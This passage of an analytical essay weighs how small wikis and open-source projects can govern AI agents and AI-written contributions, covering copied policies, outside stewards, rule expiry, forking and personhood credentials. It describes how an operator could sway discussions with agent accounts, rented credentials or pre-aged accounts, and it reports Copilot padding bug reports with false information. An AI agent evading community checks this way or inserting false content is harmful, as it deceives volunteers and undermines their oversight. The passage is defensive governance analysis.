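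A small community may not have the resources that a borrowed rule requires. Ghostty keeps a public list of people who submit bad AI-written work and invites other projects to use it. Six volunteers who copied the list would be banning people on evidence they had never seen. IFTAS describes the same problem in small social networks, which have no time to make their own blocklists and so adopt ones they can't vet.

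Copies also go out of date. Feed The Beast Wiki's bot policy covers repetitive, script-like edits and refers readers to Wikipedia's policy for general standards. It has carried a notice since October 2015 that it is unfinished. Newer rules can go out of date within months. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy and found that maintainers had already revised about half, though only eight dated from before 2026. They also report that the Linux kernel has dropped its requirement to name the AI model used. A project that copied the kernel's original text would still require the name. A small project can avoid this by linking to the larger project's rule, but then the larger project's maintainers can change the rule for both without knowing that the small project uses it.

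### Asking an outsider to decide

The six volunteers could ask their host or a neighbouring project for someone to close a discussion. Stewards, who are volunteers with powers across all Wikimedia sites, already do something similar for small wikis. A person who wants bot status on a small wiki links to the local discussion on Wikimedia's *Steward requests/Bot status* page, and a steward handles the request. If a wiki has no community, the standard bot policy applies.

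A steward can tell whether a few local editors agreed to a bot, but not as easily whether they understood it. If two of the three people in the discussion work for the operator, the steward may see only that all three agreed. The volunteers' four hours of briefing should therefore cover everyone's declared interests as well as the arguments.

Outsiders are also short of time. IFTAS, which helps small communities, was down to one full-time, unpaid staff member and had stopped running some of its services. Two small projects could agree to close each other's discussions, which would take perhaps three hours per decision. The arrangement would be fairly robust as long as the same company didn't sell agents to both, although each project might be lenient with the other to keep its help.

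### Setting short expiry dates

A short expiry date lets a small group adopt an imperfect rule quickly, because its members know they can correct it soon. If each review takes six hours, a rule that expires every three months needs 24 hours of review a year, which is manageable, though tedious if nothing has changed.

Groups often call a rule temporary without giving an end date. Yang and colleagues describe how tldraw, a drawing tool, stopped taking code from outsiders as "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions". That leaves the timing to GitHub. An end date six months away would at least have made tldraw's maintainers reconsider the policy, even if they then kept it.

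The main weakness is that nobody may turn up for the review. On a wiki where one person does most of the work, a rule can lapse because that person is on holiday. The volunteers should put the date in more than one person's calendar.

### Leaving or forking

If a host won't provide the controls a community needs, the community can move to another host. The Zig programming language project, which bans all AI-written contributions, moved its main repository from GitHub to the nonprofit host Codeberg in late 2025. According to Yang and colleagues, Zig's maintainers had complained that GitHub's Copilot turned users' simple bug descriptions into long monologues and added false information.

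A project that changes hosts gets away from the old host's products, but other people's agents can still find it at its new address. Moving would also be harder for a small community than it was for Zig, which had a foundation and a loyal following. Six volunteers might need 100 hours, or ten weeks of their spare time, to move a wiki and repair its links, and many readers would keep visiting the old site.

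Members who lose an argument with other members can instead fork the project, copying its content and continuing separately. In 2002 a group of contributors left the Spanish Wikipedia to start Enciclopedia Libre, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. Wikipedia never did, perhaps in part because they left, and the Spanish Wikipedia eventually outgrew the fork. If a community of six split, each side could have three people, five spare hours a week and the same agents to deal with.

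### Identity checks for participants

A community could also ask participants to prove that they are people. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, a group including researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed "personhood credentials" for this purpose. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) explains that these would let someone show a website that she is a person and not an AI, without disclosing personal information.

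An issuer, such as a government office or a company, first checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It might inspect an identity document or scan her iris. When she joins a wiki, her software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The software can also generate a code that stays the same on that wiki but differs on every other site. The wiki can then refuse her a second account, and two sites can't use the codes to link her accounts.

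This would be a strong defence against an operator with 60 accounts, because he would need 60 people's credentials. It would not stop him from letting an agent write under his own credential. Four employees of one company would still count as four people, and their credentials would not show that they were colleagues. He could also rent credentials. If people charged $20 each and five extra voices could sway a discussion, swaying it would cost him only $100.

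*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes ways for a person to give an agent limited authority that others can verify. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) deals more broadly with how agents could prove who they act for and what they may do. These ideas suit operators who want to be open, but counting agents is harder. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), proofs of personhood don't carry over to agents, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost, and no current standard guarantees that two AI voters are distinct. It suggests tying an agent's identity to a statement from its operator, a fingerprint of its model or a deposit of money, but treats the problem as unsolved.

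Much of the burden would fall on the volunteers. Someone who writes under a false name about her own government may not want any official body to know that she has applied for a credential, even if the wiki never learns who she is. Others have no suitable documents, or won't let a company scan their eyes and may also distrust the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded World, the best-known iris-scanning scheme, so a wiki that used it to control OpenAI's agents would be relying on a business with close ties to OpenAI.

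If the requirement drove away one of the six volunteers, the wiki would lose about 87 hours a year, more than the first six safeguards in the budget take together. The wiki could instead limit decisions on a proposal to accounts that were active before it appeared. This would take almost no work, and nobody would have to give a name. But it would shut out sincere newcomers, and an operator could get around it by having his agents open accounts and make a few harmless edits months before he needs them.
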